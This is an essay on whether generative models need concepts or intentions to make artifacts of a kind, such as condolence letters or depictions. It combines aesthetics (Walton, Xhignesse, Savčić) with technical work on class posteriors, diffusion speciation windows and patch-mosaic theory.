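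Whether a model intends anything depends partly on what an intention is. Xhignesse stays neutral on this but describes a standard causal theory, in which a person acts intentionally when a desire for some result and a belief about how to achieve it together cause the action. The paint bucket example shows that the desire and belief must also cause the action in the right way.

Developers train language models to produce probable text, but training a model to do a task well doesn't by itself give it a desire to do the task. Even if a model did intend to produce probable text, that intention wouldn't be enough, because making a G has to entail making an F. Producing probable text doesn't entail producing a letter of condolence, since it results in one only when such a letter is a likely continuation of the text so far.

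A better candidate is the intention to write something that will comfort Margaret. A model might have an internal state that represents this result and steers the writing towards it, which would be at least close to an intention. But this intention already includes most of the purpose of a condolence letter. So a model that intended to write one only indirectly would not need the concept of the genre, but it would still need to represent the genre's purpose. A haiku, by contrast, could come from a system that intended to write three short lines about a frog, with a certain number of syllables in each, and represented no purpose.

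Xhignesse's view also makes it easier for the person who writes the prompt to count as the maker. Someone who types "My neighbour's husband died on Tuesday, what can I send her?" wants to comfort the neighbour and may not know there is a recognised kind of letter for this. Thomasson might have to ask whether that person's concept is substantive enough. For Xhignesse, the wish to send comforting words could be sufficient, as long as prompting a model and sending the result is a way of making a letter.

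The view is stricter about other senders. Suppose a manager sets up software to email customers after a death in the family, solely to stop them from closing their accounts. A message can keep a customer without being a letter of condolence. If nobody else involved has a better intention, these emails are not condolence letters, even if they are word for word the same as sincere ones.

### Whether intentions decide the kind at all

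Some philosophers go further and deny that intentions determine an artifact's kind. They agree that nothing is an artifact without an intention behind it, but they treat what makes it an artifact of a particular kind as a separate question. They argue that intending to make something of a certain kind is not enough to produce one, as shown by "faith-based artifacts" such as Koslicki's amulets, which don't work however sincerely their makers believe in them. They conclude that an artifact's capacities determine its kind.

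The examples show at most that the intention isn't sufficient, which Thomasson already accepts. Showing that it isn't necessary either requires the further claim that a thing's capacities alone determine its category. That claim would include the accidental cases that Xhignesse excludes. If a potter tried to make a vase and it turned out to be an excellent drinking cup, it would be a cup. Likewise, a generated page would be a condolence letter if it could do what condolence letters do. Anyone's intention to produce some text would be enough to make the page an artifact, so the model itself would need no concept or intention.

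Kendall Walton takes a position in between, treating the artist's intention as one consideration among several. His 1970 paper *Categories of Art* asks which category people should perceive a work in. As Savčić explains, Walton thinks the answer affects what the work is like. Relative to a category, a work's standard features help to place it there, its variable features make no difference to whether it belongs, and its contra-standard features count against its belonging. For paintings, flatness is standard and the choice of colours is variable.

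Walton imagines a society that has no paintings but has an art form called guernicas. All guernicas share the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but their surfaces stick out in different ways. People there would see Picasso's picture as an unusually flat guernica, and they might find it cold and lifeless, whereas we find it violent and dynamic. If neither category were correct, neither reaction could be mistaken, and Walton thinks this would conflict with too much of how we ordinarily talk about art.

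He says four things count towards a category being the correct one for a work: the work has many features that are standard for the category, it is better when people perceive it in that category than in others, the artist intended or expected people to perceive it that way, and the category was well established in the society where the artist produced the work.

Walton argued that we should hear Arnold Schoenberg's earliest twelve-tone pieces as twelve-tone music because Schoenberg intended it, since the category was not yet established. Daniel Nathan objected in 1973 that a work's own features nearly always determine its category, and that a sensitive critic could have worked out the new category from the notes alone. Walton replied that a work's features also fit endless absurd categories. A piece by Stravinsky belongs with all the works whose first, seventeenth and twenty-first harmonic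 intervals are major seconds and which share a few other such peculiarities. Something besides the notes has to rule these categories out. But the fact that no society recognises them would do that just as well as the fact that Stravinsky never thought of them. Walton's reply therefore shows that history matters, but not that the artist's intention is indispensable.

### Pictures without a correct category

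Savčić applies the four considerations to AICAN, an image generator from Rutgers University. AICAN is a variant of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces pictures and another tries to tell them apart from real examples. The AICAN team trained it on more than 80,000 images from five centuries of Western art, labelled by style. Training rewards the generator for pictures that resemble art but penalises it for pictures that fit an established style, such as Baroque or Impressionism. In a test that mixed AICAN's pictures with works by human artists, three-quarters of participants could not reliably tell which were which.

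Savčić accepts that AICAN's pictures have many features that are standard for various categories, and that viewers can enjoy them more in one category than in another. But AICAN is not a person in an art-historical context, so it doesn't intend people to see its pictures in any particular way. And because training steers it away from established styles, its pictures don't belong to an established category either. So no category is the correct one. If AICAN had produced one of Mondrian's grids, viewers who found it dense and vivid would be as right as those who found it sparse and cold. Savčić concludes that we should treat such pictures as we treat clouds and mountains, which can be beautiful but are not works of art.

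One objection is that an AICAN picture obviously belongs to some categories, such as images, digital art and perhaps abstract art. Savčić replies that these are too broad. To hear a piece by Brahms correctly, one has to hear it as a work in Brahms's own style as well as a Romantic sonata. Another objection is that the researchers are themselves people in an art-historical context, who set out to produce pictures that viewers would take as new art outside the known styles. Savčić limits the argument to pictures that no human artist has modified, but that doesn't exclude the intentions of the system's designers.

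The argument is much weaker for models that follow established styles, which is what ordinary GANs do and what most people want from an image generator. A generated Impressionist landscape has the standard features, looks better as an Impressionist landscape than as a blurred photograph, and belongs to an established category. It lacks only the artist's intention, unless the user's intention counts. Walton evidently doesn't require every consideration to be met, because Schoenberg's early pieces had a correct category that was not established. Savčić's demand for narrower categories doesn't help the argument either, because users can ask for a picture in the style of Monet. Walton's categories also depend only on what people can perceive. He treats "apparent etchings" as a category instead of etchings, because people can't always see how a print was made, and a generated picture can be an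 apparent etching.

People also learn these categories in a way that resembles how a model is trained. In the symposium that Cavedon-Taylor introduced as *"Categories of Art" at 50* (2020), Madeleine Ransom argues that viewers learn to see works as Cubist by looking at many Cubist works, and that in principle they need no knowledge of art history. Experts use that history earlier, when they decide which works to hang together in a museum or print together in a book. Ransom calls these selections "training sets" and points out that a biased one will skew viewers' judgments. She is writing about people who look at art, but the same could be true of a maker. A model's pictures might fall into the right categories because historians had already sorted and labelled the pictures it learned from.

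Condolence letters are an established category too, so a generated one does well on every consideration except intention. Walton doubted that his account applied straightforwardly to literature, but Stacie Friend has extended it to texts. She notes that *Gulliver's Travels* is at once a fantasy adventure, a political satire and a parody of travel writing. Intention matters more when several established categories fit, as they do here. A letter that solemnly mourns an office coffee machine could be a joke or a model's mistake. If neither the user nor the model intended anything by it, there may be no correct answer as to which it is.

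In *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence*, Vlaad (2026) is more willing to count generated works as art and argues that some AI images qualify under contemporary accounts of art. For generated texts, Vlaad appeals to a postulated author, whom readers suppose to be behind the text. Readers could then decide whether the coffee-machine letter is a joke by asking what a person who wrote it would have meant. But any concepts this author has come from the readers, so we can't use this method to find out whether the model has them.

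### What a picture is of

A maker's intention might also determine what a thing is about. Pictures are a good test of this, because a picture can look equally like two things and be a picture of only one of them. In *The Standard of Correctness and the Ontology of Depiction*, Terrone discusses two examples from the philosopher Richard Wollheim. Some art historians saw a dog asleep at a saint's feet in a sixteenth-century engraving, but the animal is a lamb. And Wollheim, after watching many old films, looked at Holbein's portrait of Henry VIII and saw the actor Charles Laughton. In both cases the viewer really does see the dog or Laughton in the picture, but Wollheim says this is incorrect by a "standard of correctness" that comes from the artist's intentions.

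A photograph of a lamb is usually of that lamb because light from it reached the camera, even if the photographer thought it was something else. *Pictures and the Standard of Correctness* (Newall, 2011) describes a disagreement about how far this extends. Wollheim and Robert Hopkins hold that the maker's intention sets the standard of correctness, while Lopes holds that the source of the picture's information does. Newall gives photographs and other pictures different standards but derives both from a single rule.

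A generated image is hard to classify as either a handmade picture or a photograph. The philosopher P. D. Magnus considered an AI image of Karl Marx in a blog post, *Can AI let me see Karl Marx* (2022). Walton had argued that we literally see Marx when we look at a photograph of him, but not when we look at a painting, because the painting depends on what the painter believed. Magnus suggested that a photograph is "of" Marx, a painted portrait is "about" him, and the AI image merely resembles him. He was unhappy with this answer, and in a later post, *AI can't let me see Karl Marx* (2022), he wrote that he had found a better one in a part of Walton's essay he had forgotten.

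Magnus (2023), in *Generative AI and Photographic Transparency*, points out that generated images are like photographs in that their resemblance to the person named in the prompt doesn't depend on the user's beliefs. A user who thinks Marx was clean-shaven and types his name will still get an image of him with a beard. The beard comes from pictures in the training data, so the image is causally connected to Marx, though much less directly than a photograph would be.

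The strongest defence of the intentional standard is that nothing counts as depiction without a suitable intention. *Depiction and Intention*, a chapter in *Resemblance and Representation*, argues that there are no genuine counterexamples. Masotti (2026) argues in *Depiction and synthetic images* that AI-generated images provide strong counterexamples. Suppose someone asks for an old man writing at a desk, and the model produces a picture that looks unmistakably like Marx. The user had no intention involving Marx and may never have heard of him. If the picture still depicts Marx, the intentional standard is false, at least if the user is the picture's maker and the model has no intentions of its own. A defender can answer that the picture only looks like Marx, just as Holbein's portrait looked like Laughton.

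Masotti considers three ways to respond and has doubts about all of them. One is to adopt a theory of depiction that doesn't involve intention. Such theories already had well-known problems, and Masotti argues that synthetic images give them serious new counterexamples. If a picture depicts whoever it resembles, a generated picture of a king who looks equally like Henry VIII and Laughton would seem to depict both or neither. Theories on which a picture depicts the source of its information have trouble with the picture of Marx, which has too many sources because the model learned about beards from thousands of other men.

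Another response keeps intention but changes whose intention matters or what it has to include. For some images, the natural choice is the user's intention. *Deepfakes and depiction* (2023) argues that fake or altered pictures and videos made with deep learning depict someone only insofar as their creators intend them to, because the creator has about as much control as someone making a drawing or a painting. That is plausible when a person chooses whose face to put into which video, but it doesn't help with the unplanned image of Marx. The model's developers had no intention about that image, and the photographers whose work the model learned from intended only their own pictures.

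The remaining response is that synthetic images don't depict anything. This avoids the counterexamples, but Masotti thinks it has implausible consequences, including ethical ones. For instance, if somebody circulated a generated picture of a colleague taking a bribe, the colleague could not complain that it was a picture of her. She could still complain that people would take it for one, but that seems to leave out part of what is wrong.

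It might be better to allow that a picture's standard of correctness can be incomplete. According to Terrone, the standard can specify, among other things, what kind of thing the picture shows, which individual it is, and the place and time of the scene. Some of these can be missing. Renoir's painting of a dance at the Moulin de la Galette shows particular people, but a viewer doesn't need to know who they are to understand it. The unplanned Marx could likewise be a picture of an old man at a desk, but nobody in particular. Some difficulty remains, because something still has to make it a picture of a man. For a clear picture, the user's request may be enough. If a user asks only for "a saint" and a curled-up animal appears at her feet, there may be no fact about whether it is a lamb or a dog.

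The subject of a letter is often easier to settle, because letters contain names. If a user types that Margaret's husband David died on Tuesday, the letter is about the David the user meant, and the model only has to keep using the name. If the model writes the same letter without a prompt, it isn't about any particular David.

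## The view that accurate generation forces a model to encode categories

A system without intentions might still have to keep track of what kind of thing it is producing. The argument is that if the training data contain several kinds of item, the right next step usually depends on which kind the current item is likely to be. A model that reliably takes the right step must therefore respond to that likelihood, even if it was trained without labels for the kinds.

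### Two classes on a number line

Suppose each training item is a single number. Half of the numbers come from a lower class centred at −2 and half from an upper class centred at +2, and within each class they vary around the centre with a variance of 1. The model sees all the numbers together, without labels. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, derive the score function for mixtures like this one from a rule that holds for any set of classes $s$:

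$$\nabla_x\log p(x)=\sum_s p(s\mid x)\,\nabla_x\log p(x\mid s)$$

The correct direction for the whole collection is the average of the directions for the separate classes, weighted by the class posterior $p(s\mid x)$, which is the probability of each class given the item in its current state. This follows from writing $p(x)$ as the sum of $p(s)\,p(x\mid s)$ over the classes, taking the gradient of its logarithm and applying Bayes' rule.

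If the number 0.5 belongs to the upper class, the correct direction is $2-0.5=1.5$, which points up, and if it belongs to the lower class, the correct direction is $-2-0.5=-2.5$, which points down. Because 0.5 is nearer to +2 than to −2, the odds that it belongs to the upper class are $e^{4\times 0.5}$, or about 7.4 to 1, which is a posterior probability of about 0.88. The correct direction overall is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, which is $0.88\times1.5-0.12\times2.5$, or about 1.02. A model that treated the two classes as equally likely would get −0.5 and move the number the wrong way.

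The posterior also changes with the noise level. Suppose the training process mixes 10 per cent of each number with 90 per cent of standard random noise. The class centres move to −0.2 and +0.2, and a value of 0.5 now gives the upper class a posterior of only 0.56. The classes are therefore almost equally likely near the start of generation. Once a number has reached 2 and little noise is left, the upper class is nearly certain and the lower one hardly affects the next step.

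The rule holds however we divide the data. If we assigned every training item to one of two classes by tossing a coin, the sum would still be correct, but both classes would have the same direction, so the weights would make no difference. The sum would also be correct for breeds of dog, or for a grouping that nobody has named. So accuracy requires a model to respond to whichever groupings change the right next step, whether or not people recognise them. Condolence letters are surely such a grouping, since so many of their words differ from those in other letters.

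### The same sum for text

*I Predict Therefore I Am* gives the corresponding rule for text. If $x$ is the text so far, $y$ a possible next token and $c$ a combination of hidden concepts, then

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(y\mid c)\,p(c\mid x)$$

Suppose that in emails, the word after "With" is "deepest" 30 per cent of the time in condolence emails and 1 per cent of the time in others. The right probability for "deepest" after "With" is then about 0.27 if the earlier text makes a condolence email 90 per cent likely, and about 0.04 if it makes one 10 per cent likely.

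This shows what the predictions depend on, but *I Predict Therefore I Am* also draws a conclusion about the network's internal state. A language model computes its next-token probabilities from a vector, a list of numbers in its last layer. Setting that computation equal to the sum above and solving for the vector $f(x)$ gives

$$f(x)\approx A\,[\log p(c_i\mid x)]_i+b$$

where $A$ is a fixed matrix and $b$ a fixed vector. If this is right, the network does more than behave as if it had worked out the probabilities of the concepts. Those probabilities are present in its state, in a form that a very simple calculation can partly recover.

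The result assumes that the model's predictions are exactly right. It also assumes the diversity condition, which requires the output weights for different tokens to vary enough to span every dimension of the vector. Randomly initialised networks almost certainly satisfy this condition. Single tokens must also be weak evidence about the concepts, so that exchanging one possible next token for another changes the concepts' probabilities only a little. Finally, the text must determine the concepts behind it either completely, which makes the relation exact, or almost completely, which makes it approximate.

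The most demanding assumption built into the sum is that the earlier words have no further influence on the next one once the concepts are fixed. The concept of a condolence letter doesn't meet this condition, since what follows "With deepest" depends on those two words as well as on the genre. So $c$ has to be a very detailed combination that covers the genre, the topic, the place in the sentence and much else. There are far more such combinations than there are numbers in the vector, so the vector can't preserve every detail of their probabilities. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that a model encodes the genre, but doesn't guarantee it for any particular genre.

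The tests support the result for the concepts they covered. On artificial data with known concepts, a simple classifier could read the concepts off the learned vectors more accurately when the observations left less uncertainty about the concepts. The test on Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models used 27 sets of contrasting examples, with the examples in each set differing in one two-valued concept. The direction in which the vector moved when a concept changed roughly matched the direction a classifier used to detect that concept, and did not match the directions for the other concepts. But the examples came from a collection of word analogies, so the test provides little evidence about kinds of document.

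### When a picture commits to a class

When a model generates pictures, the class posterior matters more at some stages than at others. Liu and colleagues compare the speciation window, when a sample settles into one class, such as cat or dog, with the nonlocality window, when the area around a patch isn't enough to denoise the patch accurately. Their time $t$ runs from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for pure noise, so generation goes from 1 to 0.

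The nonlocality window, a short interval during generation when local denoisers fail, comes from *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Hu and colleagues divide a picture into a small patch $A$, a ring of surroundings $B$ and the rest of the picture $C$. They then measure the conditional mutual information $I(A;C\mid B)$, which is how much information $C$ adds about $A$ once $B$ is known. When it is zero, the score function for the patch depends only on $A$ and $B$, so a local denoiser, which is given only those two regions, can do as well on the patch as one given the whole picture. On small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, local denoisers worked before and after the window but failed during it.

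Researchers locate speciation with a forward-backward experiment. They add some amount of noise to a clean picture, let a model remove it, and check whether the result still belongs to the original class. With an ideal model, the chance that the class stays the same is the average of $\sum_s q_s^2$, where $q_s$ is the posterior probability of class $s$ given the noisy picture. With ten equally common classes, this chance falls from 1 for a clean picture to 0.1 for pure noise.

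Liu and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on crops of different sizes, using one photograph from each of 100 classes and a model that generates without labels. As the noise increased, the resemblance in class between original and reconstruction dropped sharply, first for crops 64 pixels wide, then for crops 128 pixels wide, and last for whole pictures. So at some noise levels the whole picture still shows its class but a small part of it doesn't. The speciation window covers roughly this range, from the noise level where the surroundings of a patch start to lose the class to the level where the whole picture has lost it.

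Their example of zebras and leopards shows why distant parts of the picture should matter in that range. Stripes in one place help to predict stripes far away because both result from the animal being a zebra. In a nearly clean picture, the model doesn't need the distant stripes, since the fur next to the patch shows which pattern to continue. In almost pure noise, the distant stripes are too obscured to help. In between, the nearby fur is too noisy to show the pattern, but the picture as a whole may contain enough faint evidence to identify a zebra.

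### The common-cause theorem

To turn this into a theorem, Liu and colleagues assume that the label $S$ explains at least some fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the dependence between distant regions. They call this the common-cause hypothesis. If $D$ is the conditional mutual information between the patch and the distant regions at some noise level, and $D_S$ is what remains of it once the label is known, the hypothesis is that at every noise level

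$$D_S\le(1-\alpha)\,D$$

Under this hypothesis, they prove that the nonlocality window lies inside the speciation window. The proof compares the dependence between a patch and distant regions with and without knowledge of the label. Knowing the label can't reduce that dependence by more than the information the whole noisy image carries about the label, which is close to zero at high noise. The reduction also can't exceed the label information lost by seeing only the noisy surroundings instead of a clean view of the patch and its surroundings. At low noise, that loss is small if the surroundings alone reveal the label. Since the label accounts for at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the dependence, the dependence must be small at both high and low noise.

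This gives a reason to expect accurate models to use distant context exactly when the class is in doubt. But the theorem is weaker when $\alpha$ is small. If the nonlocality window is where the dependence exceeds a threshold $\delta$, the theorem's speciation window uses the threshold $\alpha\delta$. With a tiny $\alpha$, the speciation window could cover most of generation, so it would be unsurprising for it to contain the nonlocality window.

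Some labels, such as whether a picture contains an even number of objects, don't satisfy the hypothesis. No part of the picture reveals that answer by itself, and learning it can make distant regions more informative about each other. A label that specified the entire clean picture would satisfy the hypothesis perfectly, with $\alpha=1$. So the theorem doesn't single out species, or any other human category, as the cause. The theorem is also about the data, and applies to a network only as far as the network has learned the data accurately.

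Liu and colleagues looked for evidence of the hypothesis in Stable Diffusion 3, a model that generates images from text. It is a transformer, so each patch of the image can draw on all the others through attention. They restricted each patch's attention to its neighbourhood, left its access to the text intact, and measured how much the model's output changed. They did this for 64 scenes, using descriptions of three lengths and an empty prompt.

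Five-word descriptions reduced the effect of the restriction by 20.7 per cent, and descriptions of 35 to 39 words reduced it by 24.4 per cent. Most of the reduction thus came from the few words that broadly described the scene, as one would expect if the category were a common cause. But about three-quarters of the effect remained even with the long descriptions. Liu and colleagues note that the test doesn't establish their inequality directly, because restricting a trained network's attention doesn't produce the exact score function for a patch and its surroundings alone.

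### Finding the windows in working models

The theorem was a response to earlier experiments by an overlapping group. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, studied Stable Diffusion 3 and DiT-XL, a transformer that generates a picture from one of the class labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At each noise level they measured how much the model's output changed when they removed the label or prompt, and how much it changed when they removed access to distant patches. The two changes were large at the same noise levels. In DiT-XL both were largest near $t=0.2$, and in Stable Diffusion 3 both were concentrated near pure noise.

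Zhang and colleagues also intervened in the generation process to test whether a large difference at some noise level affects the finished picture. When they gave DiT-XL the label "golden retriever" only while $t$ was between 0.2 and 0.7, it produced a recognisable golden retriever. The result was much worse when they supplied the label at all times except that interval. They then moved a shorter interval along the process and found that the label helped most when the interval began near 0.4.

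They then did the same with distant context. With only nearby context throughout, DiT-XL produced small dogs that merged into one another, a patch mosaic like those the local-patterns view predicts. Allowing distant context only between 0.2 and 0.7 preserved a coherent dog much better than allowing it only outside that interval. Distant context, too, was most useful around 0.4. In forward-backward experiments, errors in the class jumped at a similar point, near 0.5. The average error per pixel rose smoothly through the same range, so it would not have revealed the change of class.

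The two kinds of measurement disagree for DiT-XL, since the label changes its output most near 0.2 but matters most for the finished picture near 0.4 or 0.5. Zhang and colleagues interpret the difference as inefficiency, with the model using the label and distant patches at stages when it no longer needs them. The measurements agree for Stable Diffusion 3, and Zhang and colleagues predict that stronger models will settle the class at higher noise levels. But there may be other explanations for these results. The two models add noise on different schedules, so the same $t$ doesn't mean the same amount of noise in both. The Stable Diffusion 3 pictures were also twice as wide, and in the mixtures that Liu and colleagues solved exactly, both windows move towards pure noise as pictures get larger, because every extra pixel adds a little evidence about the class.

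In these experiments, a label or prompt often supplied the category, and both models had been trained on labelled or captioned pictures. The experiments are therefore better evidence about when a network uses category information than about whether it would work out the category unaided. The crop experiment is more relevant to the second question, because its model had no labels and still restored the right class from a moderately noisy picture.

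There is less direct evidence for text. The common-cause theorem covers models that generate text one token at a time, but Liu and colleagues have tested it only on diffusion models. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) presents a related theory that treats both sentences and pictures as trees, with large features made up of smaller ones. The theory predicts an abrupt transition during generation by diffusion, and Favero found one in both language and images.

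### What a correct step leaves open

A model need not have a separate internal state for the class posterior, even if the correct step depends on that posterior. For example, a table could list the correct direction for every number between −5 and 5, to two decimal places. At 0.5 the entry would be 1.02. The table doesn't list a probability for either class, but we can recover one by adding the input (0.5) and 2 to the entry and dividing by 4, which gives 0.88. So the table encodes the class posterior but doesn't represent the class, because it has no internal state that it uses as a sign of the class.

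No network could store a lookup table for whole pictures or letters, since there are far too many. A network that gets new cases right must therefore use some shorter calculation, and an obvious candidate is one that computes something like the class posterior partway through. This is a good reason to expect a state that encodes the posterior, but it does not prove that there must be one.

Mathematical work gives mixed results on how far a model's outputs determine its internal states. *All or None* (2024) describes conditions under which two language models with exactly the same next-token probabilities must have the same internal vectors, apart from an invertible linear transformation. The vectors must have the same number of dimensions, and the models must use all of them. But real models match the data only approximately, so the guarantee fails. Nielsen and Marconato (2025), in *When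 Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that models can come arbitrarily close to the best possible fit and still have dissimilar internal vectors. They also observed this in image models trained on a standard set of small photographs.

Dissimilar vectors might still both encode the category, just as two maps of Toronto in different projections both show its streets. Hong (2026) points out in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* that if two texts call for different next-token probabilities, the model's final state must differ between them for its predictions to be as accurate as possible. The state can lose any information about the past that doesn't affect the next token without making that prediction less accurate. A perfectly accurate model therefore needs to distinguish a condolence letter from a thank-you letter only at the points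 where the difference affects the next token.

### Reading back instead of remembering

Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Belief State Transformer* that perfect next-token prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has a belief state, meaning a summary of the past that is sufficient for predicting the future. Given only this summary, one could sample whole continuations with the right probabilities. With a belief state, a model could predict how the rest of a letter is likely to go, as a writer could who knows what kind of letter it is.

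Their counterexample uses just two training sequences, ACA and BCB, which are equally common. C follows both A and B, so a perfect predictor can be in the same state after either letter. That state doesn't determine whether the sequence will end in A or B. To predict the last letter correctly, the predictor can read the first letter again.

When a prompt asks a language model for a condolence letter to Margaret, the word after "Dear" is "Margaret" whatever kind of letter it is, so the model's state at that point can leave the kind out. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that attention removes the pressure to keep a summary, because a transformer can always go back to the earlier tokens. They prove that a network would have to form a belief state if it perfectly met an additional training objective, which is to make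 its next internal state predictable from its current one and the next token.

Hu and colleagues also show that ordinary training can teach a model a shortcut. In one task, the network receives a map of several paths leading out from a centre and must write out the path to a given goal. Ordinary next-token models learned to pick a path at random and follow it, so with five paths they were right at most a fifth of the time. A model that also learned to predict backwards from the end solved every version. The ordinary models show that a model can get most tokens right but miss the one that the rest depend on. Because they didn't generate accurately, they aren't a counterexample to the claim that accurate generation forces a model to encode categories.

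The argument about categories doesn't need a belief state, however. A model that works out the kind of letter afresh whenever it matters still encodes the kind at those moments. It also can't easily drift from one kind to another if its predictions are accurate enough. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) limits how well any test of the next $k$ tokens can tell a model's text from real text. If the model's predictions diverge from the true ones by an average of $\epsilon$ per token, the test's advantage over guessing is at most $\sqrt{k\epsilon/2}$. At $\epsilon=0.001$, a test of the next 50 tokens has an advantage of at most 0.16. Such a test could check whether a condolence letter has turned into an invoice. But this guarantee is about the text, and the model could meet it with many different internal states.

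Small transformers form something like belief states without any extra training objective. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a network on sequences generated by five hidden processes running side by side. Each token was an arbitrary number standing for the combined output of all five, and nothing in the training data showed that there were five processes. The researchers could still recover from the network's internal activity what an ideal observer would believe about each process. The network also kept these beliefs separate, using about the 10 dimensions needed to track each process on its own rather than the 242 needed to track every combination of their states.

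This gives some support to the view that models encode hidden categories, but it doesn't contradict the result about ACA and BCB. In the sequences that Shai and colleagues used, beliefs about each process correspond exactly to predictions about its next output, so a network that predicted the next token perfectly had to keep those beliefs. It didn't have to give each process its own part of the internal state, but it did. Early in training, networks did this even when the processes were linked and treating them separately made the predictions worse. Training seems to favour tidy internal states that accuracy alone doesn't require.

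### Categories with no visible mark

Even perfect accuracy cannot force a model to encode a category that makes no difference to the data. Danto's look-alike objects are one example, and condolence letters that a company sends only to keep its customers could be another. Suppose half the letters in a collection came from such companies and half from people who wanted to comfort the reader, and the wording of the two halves was statistically identical. Each letter would have a one-half probability of being sincere, whatever its wording. Liu and colleagues prove that a label and an item share no information exactly when the label's probability given the item always equals its overall proportion. The next-word probabilities would also be the same for both groups at every point, so their average would be the same however the groups were weighted. A model could therefore generate these letters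 perfectly without distinguishing the sincere ones from the rest.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* notes that, in cases like this, a speaker's intent can remain unobservable in the text. But its main result holds only when the text nearly determines the concepts, so it doesn't apply to an intent that can't be inferred from the text.

A letter's purpose usually leaves some trace in the text, such as the omission of debts from a comforting letter, and an accurate model has to pick up such traces. But training on the letters alone can't determine which of two overlapping categories the model has picked up. If every letter written to comfort somebody used comforting phrases and no other letter did, a state that tracked "written to comfort" would predict the text as well as one that tracked "contains comforting phrases".

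The defender's best reply is that language models learn from much more than the letters. A novel may include a flawless condolence letter and reveal a chapter later that its author wanted the widow's money. Etiquette guides explain what such letters are for, and widows write back to say which ones helped. To predict these texts well, a model has to respond to differences of purpose and history that the letters themselves don't show. Whether a model must encode a category therefore depends on how much of the context around its outputs is in the training data. A model trained only on condolence letters would not need to encode that they are for comforting people, but one trained on most of what people have written about death might.

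## The view that local patterns are enough

The argument from accuracy assumes that a model learns the distribution its training examples came from. But the training set is finite, and a diffusion model that fitted it perfectly would produce only copies of the examples. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) argue that one family of networks avoids this by building new pictures out of small patches of training pictures, and that no part of the process keeps track of the whole picture.

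### Why a perfect learner only copies

Suppose there are $N$ training pictures, $x^{(1)}$ to $x^{(N)}$. The exact score function for noisy versions of them is

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)=\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,(\alpha_t x^{(i)}-x_t)$$

The weight $w_i$ is the probability that the noisy picture $x_t$ started out as training picture $i$. It is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert x_t-\alpha_t x^{(i)}\rVert^2/2\sigma_t^2)$, so it is largest for the training picture that $x_t$ most resembles. The weighted average has the same form as the earlier average over classes, with each training picture as its own class.

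An example is a training set of just two numbers, −2 and +2, with the factor $\alpha_t$ ignored. If the current value is 0.5 and $\sigma_t$ is 1, the odds that it started out as +2 are about 7.4 to 1. If $\sigma_t$ is 0.5, they are about 3,000 to 1. The formula pulls the value towards +2, which raises the odds of +2, which strengthens the pull, until generation ends at exactly +2. With pictures, the same feedback ends at an exact copy of a training picture.

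So anything new that a diffusion model produces comes from an error in its score function. Most errors would presumably produce rubbish, so the puzzle is why the errors real networks make produce plausible new pictures.

### From whole pictures to patches

Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which process a picture by passing small grids of weights across it. Two features of this design, locality and translation symmetry, stop a network from learning the exact formula. Locality means that the direction for each pixel depends only on a patch around it. Translation symmetry means that the network applies the same rule everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

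Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best score function that each restriction allows. Symmetry alone adds little, since the system can then produce only shifted copies of its training pictures. Locality alone lets different parts of a picture follow different training pictures, but every part has to stay where it was. An eye from the upper left of one portrait can appear only at the upper left. With both restrictions, a patch from anywhere in any training picture can turn up anywhere, and the direction for pixel $q$ becomes

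$$\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}\sum_{P} w_P\,(\alpha_t P_0-x_{t,q})$$

The sum runs over every patch $P$ in the training set, and $P_0$ is the value of the pixel at its centre. The weight $w_P$ is the probability that the noisy patch around $q$ started out as $P$. The feedback works as before but now runs separately for each pixel, so distant pixels can end up matching patches from different pictures. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process settles, every pixel ends up with exactly the value at the centre of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble. They call the resulting image a patch mosaic.

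Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfect learner could produce only those two. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, a finished picture only has to be made of black and white pixels that each match the majority colour of the patch around them. A lone white pixel on a black background fails, because eight of the nine pixels in its patch are black. A white stripe one pixel wide also fails, because six of the nine are black. A stripe two pixels wide passes, because six of the nine are white. In a picture 32 pixels wide whose left and right edges join, nearly five million arrangements of vertical stripes pass, as do many other patterns.

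Both training pictures were a single colour, but almost none of the pictures that meet the condition are, because a 3-by-3 patch can't show whether the rest of the picture matches it.

### Comparing the formula with trained networks

To test whether real networks work this way, Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network, a ResNet and a UNet, on four collections of small images. Their formula needs no training, but it needs a patch size for each noise level. They chose each size by comparing the formula's directions with those of the trained network. The best size shrank during generation to 3 by 3.

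They then gave each network and the formula the same 100 samples of starting noise and compared the finished pictures pixel by pixel. The table gives the median $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match. The "copying" columns show how well the perfect learner's pictures matched the same network's.

| Training pictures | ResNet, patches | ResNet, copying | UNet, patches | UNet, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
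| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The figure for the UNet on faces comes from the version of the formula without translation symmetry; with the symmetry, it is 0.85. Each pixel in a UNet can depend on the entire picture, so the network can use the pixel's position, which helps when eyes and mouths are always in about the same place. The ResNet can't do this, because each of its pixels depends on an area of at most 17 by 17 pixels.

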